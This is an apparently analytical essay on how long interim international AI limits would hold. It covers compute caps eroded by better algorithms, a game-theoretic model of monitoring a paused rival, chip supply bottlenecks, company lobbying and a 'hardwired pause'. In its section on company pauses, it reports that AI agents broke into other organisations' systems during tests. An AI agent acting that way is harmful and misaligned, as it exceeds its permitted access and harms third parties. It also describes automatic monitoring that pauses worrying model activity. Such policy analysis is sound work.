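The most important reason is that interim regimes differ from one another. Suppose half of them have a 20% chance of a successor each year and the other half have none, because some government will always block it. The average chance in the first year is still 10%. After five years, 66% of the regimes remain, and three-quarters of those are blocked. The average chance of a successor in the sixth year is therefore about 5%, although no individual regime's prospects have changed. After thirty years half of the regimes still exist, compared with 4% under the constant 10% rate.

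Any real regime could still be replaced. GATT looked permanent for decades before governments found a package that made replacing it worthwhile. But each year without a successor is some evidence that a regime is one of those replaced slowly, so governments five years into an interim arrangement should usually expect to wait longer from that point than its founders expected to wait at the start.

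## How the politics of AI differs from the historical cases

Most of the historical regimes governed activities that changed slowly. Whaling in 1990 had changed little since 1982, and Intelsat relied on geostationary satellites throughout its interim period. AI could change a great deal between an interim agreement's signing and its first renewal. An AI regime would also restrict private companies more than governments, and those companies depend on a few chip suppliers. Some of these differences could help a regime stay formally in force, but most would make it harder to keep the regime effective.

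### Fifteen doublings

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double 15 times during a five-year agreement, increasing by a factor of about 33,000. If a system could handle one-hour tasks when governments signed, its successors could handle tasks that take a person 16 working years when the agreement expired. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives slower doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. Even a seven-month doubling time would mean an increase by a factor of about 380 over five years.

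These figures are not forecasts. METR, which runs the best-known measurements, considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A binding limit would also change the rate, because the estimates come from years when developers could use all the computing power they could afford. If the limit worked, the 15 doublings would indicate roughly how much progress the parties were giving up, and so how tempted they would be to leave.

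Rapid progress therefore makes a regime that needs renewal more likely to lapse, because by the vote in year five the technology would be far more valuable than when governments agreed to limit it. A regime that continues by default could remain legally in force, but its rules would go out of date sooner. MIRI's draft calls for review conferences every three years, which would be nine doublings apart.

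The speed of AI progress also strengthens the case for starting with an interim agreement. Intelsat's permanent agreement took 21 months to be signed and ratified, or about five doublings at the four-month rate. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Provisional application, which GATT's founders used, is one of the few ways for a treaty to take effect quickly.

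### A cap that loosens by itself

Better algorithms would gradually erode any fixed limit on computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times the permitted amount when an agreement starts. Developers could train it legally after about 4.2 years at the lower rate, or about 13 months at the higher rate. How long a five-year cap would remain effective therefore depends on a rate that researchers have estimated very differently.

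The cap could fail in this way even if every party complied. Dangerous training runs would also become possible on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such a run.

Someone must therefore keep lowering the cap, and if each reduction requires unanimous agreement, any party can weaken the cap by refusing. MIRI would let the agreement's technical body adjust thresholds immediately when waiting would be dangerous, and the change would last for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. The post *AI breakout time* suggests defining the limit by how long a skilled team would need to break out of it. This limit would tighten as methods improved, if the parties could agree on an estimate of that time.

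Barnett also expects governments to need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But restrictions on people would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. A regime that started before then would be more likely to last in substance.

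### Why a complete pause gets harder to keep

Even if both sides stopped all work on more capable AI, their growing stocks of chips could undermine the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The gap between them stays the same, but the follower would need less and less time to close it in secret, which leaves the leader less time to detect the breach and respond.

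In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter the follower, measured in expected findings a month, equals 0.383 divided by the number of months available for a response. The 0.383 reflects how tempting cheating is under the assumed payoffs. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 expected findings a month, because more monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (expected findings a month) | Would both countries pay for it? |
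|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Gan estimates that voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides would extend this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. Gan compares these periods with Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

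Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also decisive, even though a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the final milestone first in the same calibration. "Deterrence" means only that cheating brings no gain on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater has a 68% chance of getting away with it.

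The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, because anything that lets a cheating party catch up faster leaves less time to respond. In Gan's example, a promise to detect any breach within a year would be adequate at the start. But if the follower cheated 12 months into the pause and inspectors took ten months to notice, the follower would already have overtaken the leader. Treaty drafters could allow for this by shortening the detection deadline each year.

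### Preparing for the last day

If the term were fixed, developers could spend its final years buying chips and improving algorithms for the day the limit expired. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the first training run after expiry could have about 250,000 times the effective computing power of the largest one possible at the start.

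The real jump would probably be smaller, because a limit on training would discourage some investment in chips. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that manufacturing capacity also restricts how fast companies can expand. But the lapse of an AI limit could still allow years of delayed progress to happen at once. The end of the moratorium on digital duties had no comparable effect. The closest historical parallel is the stored warheads that the United States and Russia could put back on missiles after New START.

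Finke notes that an agreement might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. He would also raise the cap in steps once the parties had accepted conditions for relaxing it. This would spread out the surge unless the parties failed to agree on conditions and the limit lapsed.

The prospect of a surge after a limit expires could make the limit either more or less likely to stay formally in force. Governments might renew it because they feared the surge, or leave early to get ahead of the others. States might also rush to act before a limit starts, since Barnett expects that they might stockpile chips if they saw a prohibition coming.

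### Few suppliers, several vetoes

One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips. An agreement to control their supply might therefore need only the United States, China and a few supplier governments. If each party independently favoured renewal with probability 0.95, all parties would agree 74% of the time in a group of six and 21% of the time in a group of thirty.

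An agreement among few parties is easier to reach and renew. But the other parties cannot easily replace any of the six, so each has a strong veto, like the states whose ratification the test-ban treaty requires.

The bottleneck may also weaken. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China has not come close to building the whole supply chain itself. But it is trying to, partly because the United States and its allies have cut it off from some suppliers. CNAS argues that every chip sent to China is one fewer for American companies. If the United States restricts chip sales on that basis, China has more reason to build its own supply, and the bottleneck will be less useful for a joint limit later.

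A pause could be less stable if the two countries had more equal computing power. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Letting China buy more chips might make an agreement fairer and easier to sign, but also harder to keep.

### Companies with a stake in renewal

In the nuclear treaties, governments limited their own armed forces. An AI limit would restrict companies that could lobby every government with a vote on renewal. Barnett expects these companies to oppose restraint, perhaps using their own AI systems to influence the public. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI has postponed its own until after this year. Shareholders who bought in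 expecting a limit to expire would have a strong interest in its expiry.

Three advocates of a long pause warn in Mint that the developers of existing models could become privileged monopolists during a pause. Those developers might support extending it while newer competitors opposed an extension. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing for a share offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing proves nothing about Anthropic's motives, but Chinese officials could suggest a commercial motive whenever the United States asked to extend a limit.

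Company lobbying is most dangerous to a regime that needs unanimous renewal, because the companies have to persuade only one government to refuse. If a regime continues by default, they are more likely to seek exemptions and higher caps, which would weaken the regime without ending it. Barnett thinks company influence is reversible, but that society's dependence on AI would be harder to reverse and would also make restraint unpopular.

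### Pauses that one company could end

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

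Both companies nevertheless paused some work that summer, after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This promise works like an acceptable-replacement clause in which the same party writes the replacement and decides whether to accept it.

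The companies lost time and money during these pauses, so voluntary restraint has some value. It is unclear what the pauses' short length shows, because the companies may have ended them once they had fixed particular security problems. Rodriguez is more critical. She says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. She blames competition, because rivals can win customers, investors and researchers in every week a company holds back.

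The ease of ending a pause cannot fully explain why the AI companies' pauses did not last. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to their missile limits for years after the limits expired, although either could have dropped them at any time. Each had a matching promise from its only serious rival and could check compliance by satellite, whereas the AI companies had several rivals, none of which paused in return.

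Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff to worrying model activity within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. An AI treaty could use a similar default and suspend a training run whenever inspectors' questions go unanswered.

### A ban with no end date

MIRI wants a halt that lasts until superintelligence can be built safely. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international prohibition while advanced AI still needs large, visible data centres. He thinks the resources needed could become too small to monitor within a few years.

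One objection is that countries outside the agreement would race ahead. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling the chip supply could deny them hardware. Their existing chips would gradually wear out, and access to the coalition's computing clusters would give them a reason to join. This is a good answer for countries with few chips, but it does not work if the United States or China stays out. MIRI accepts that both must take part.

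A harder objection follows from Miotti's own argument. If dangerous AI needs fewer resources each year, a lasting ban must become more intrusive each year. Barnett mentions monitoring smaller clusters, having internet providers look for training spread across many sites, and interviewing researchers regularly. Unless governments accepted far more surveillance than they would need at the start, a ban could remain legally in force for decades and still fail to prevent dangerous AI.

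### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training. Governments would register the older chips and phase them out.

This design reduces several of the problems above. People could keep using existing AI, so they would lose less from the pause. It would slow Gan's clock, because computing power for training would stop growing. Companies would have few training chips when the pause ended, so they could not prepare a sudden surge. The pause could also last longer than planned because production would have to be rebuilt, especially if the makers of approved models and inference chips lobbied for an extension.

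Better algorithms remain the main threat to the ten-year figure. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year for ten years, about two would be enough for the same job. Progress would probably be slower during the pause, because researchers need training chips to test new methods. But the proposal depends heavily on that slowdown, and Mint, which has the same authors, acknowledges that how long a pause can last depends on gains in training efficiency.

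The plan's proponents acknowledge that it needs a thorough census of existing chips, strict monitoring of factories, and patience from the US and Chinese governments. Fithian adds in Nautilus that the verification tools are still being developed. Fithian's co-author Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, thinks political will may be the hardest part.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Someone who shares this view would expect any limit to fail before its end date, because either superpower would have reason to resume work if it suspected the other of working in secret.

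The best reply to the pessimists is that rivals can restrain themselves without trust if each can check the other. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. But racing remains an equilibrium, because each country prefers to race if it expects the other to. The pessimists could therefore be right even if both governments would be better off with a pause.

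Smaller commitments might be easier to sustain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, and slow or stop specified development work when those signs appear. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit.

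An agreement of this kind could be permanent while each pause under it was temporary, so the parties would not have to renew the agreement every few years. They would still need rules for deciding when a warning sign had appeared and when work could resume. If resuming required a unanimous vote, the first pause could last as long as the whaling moratorium has lasted.

### Fear of a permanent authority

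Other critics worry that a temporary authority would stay in power or block large benefits. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they oppose creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. In an exchange quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, the participant antra argues that committees have done good only on issues that were uncontentious or out of the public eye. Some critics fear that the powers needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

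The historical interim bodies did not seize power, but none of them could inspect and shut down an industry as important as AI may become. Their record is therefore limited evidence that an interim AI body would not seize power.

A reader of *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* replies that people would want to resume development once they had good reason to trust AI. Something similar happened in molecular biology, where scientists halted certain genetic experiments in 1974 and safety guidelines replaced the halt within two years. The whaling moratorium is a counterexample, because it continued after scientists had finished their work on safe catch limits. The biologists largely controlled their own moratorium and wanted to return to work. AI developers would presumably want that too, but governments would decide whether they could.

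In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader objects that critics treat a pause as a temporary measure, while its advocates see it as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation is in place. Another commenter replies that the two seem the same. A temporary measure and a stop-gap differ if the regulation never arrives, because only a stop-gap with a successor clause would be sure to continue.

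Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine even if nobody trained a better one. A pause would therefore forgo fewer benefits, but it could still forgo some, since future models might cure diseases that present ones cannot.

### Which mistake is easier to undo?

If a limit lapses too early, governments may be unable to restore it. Barnett thinks developing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments also cannot make researchers forget better algorithms. They could still lift an unnecessary limit later, but some people might already have died because it delayed a treatment.

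This favours keeping a limit in place when the risk is uncertain, but not indefinitely. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of the benefits that the limit delays. Another year of restraint is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 15% should therefore extend the limit, while someone who puts the whole risk below 1% should let it lapse.

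The value of a pause also depends on what follows it. In Gan's scenario, which assumes a very high risk, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year mutual pause is 7% if the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger for both, and 79% if the other country continues until it reaches it too. A pause that ends on time can therefore achieve very little if one country resumes development without adequate safeguards.

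Governments can end an unnecessary limit only if they keep control of the body that enforces it. The argument from reversibility is therefore weakest on the critics' greatest fear, that governments will lose that control. The more power the body needs to stop secret AI projects, the more carefully its founders must ensure that they can still close it.
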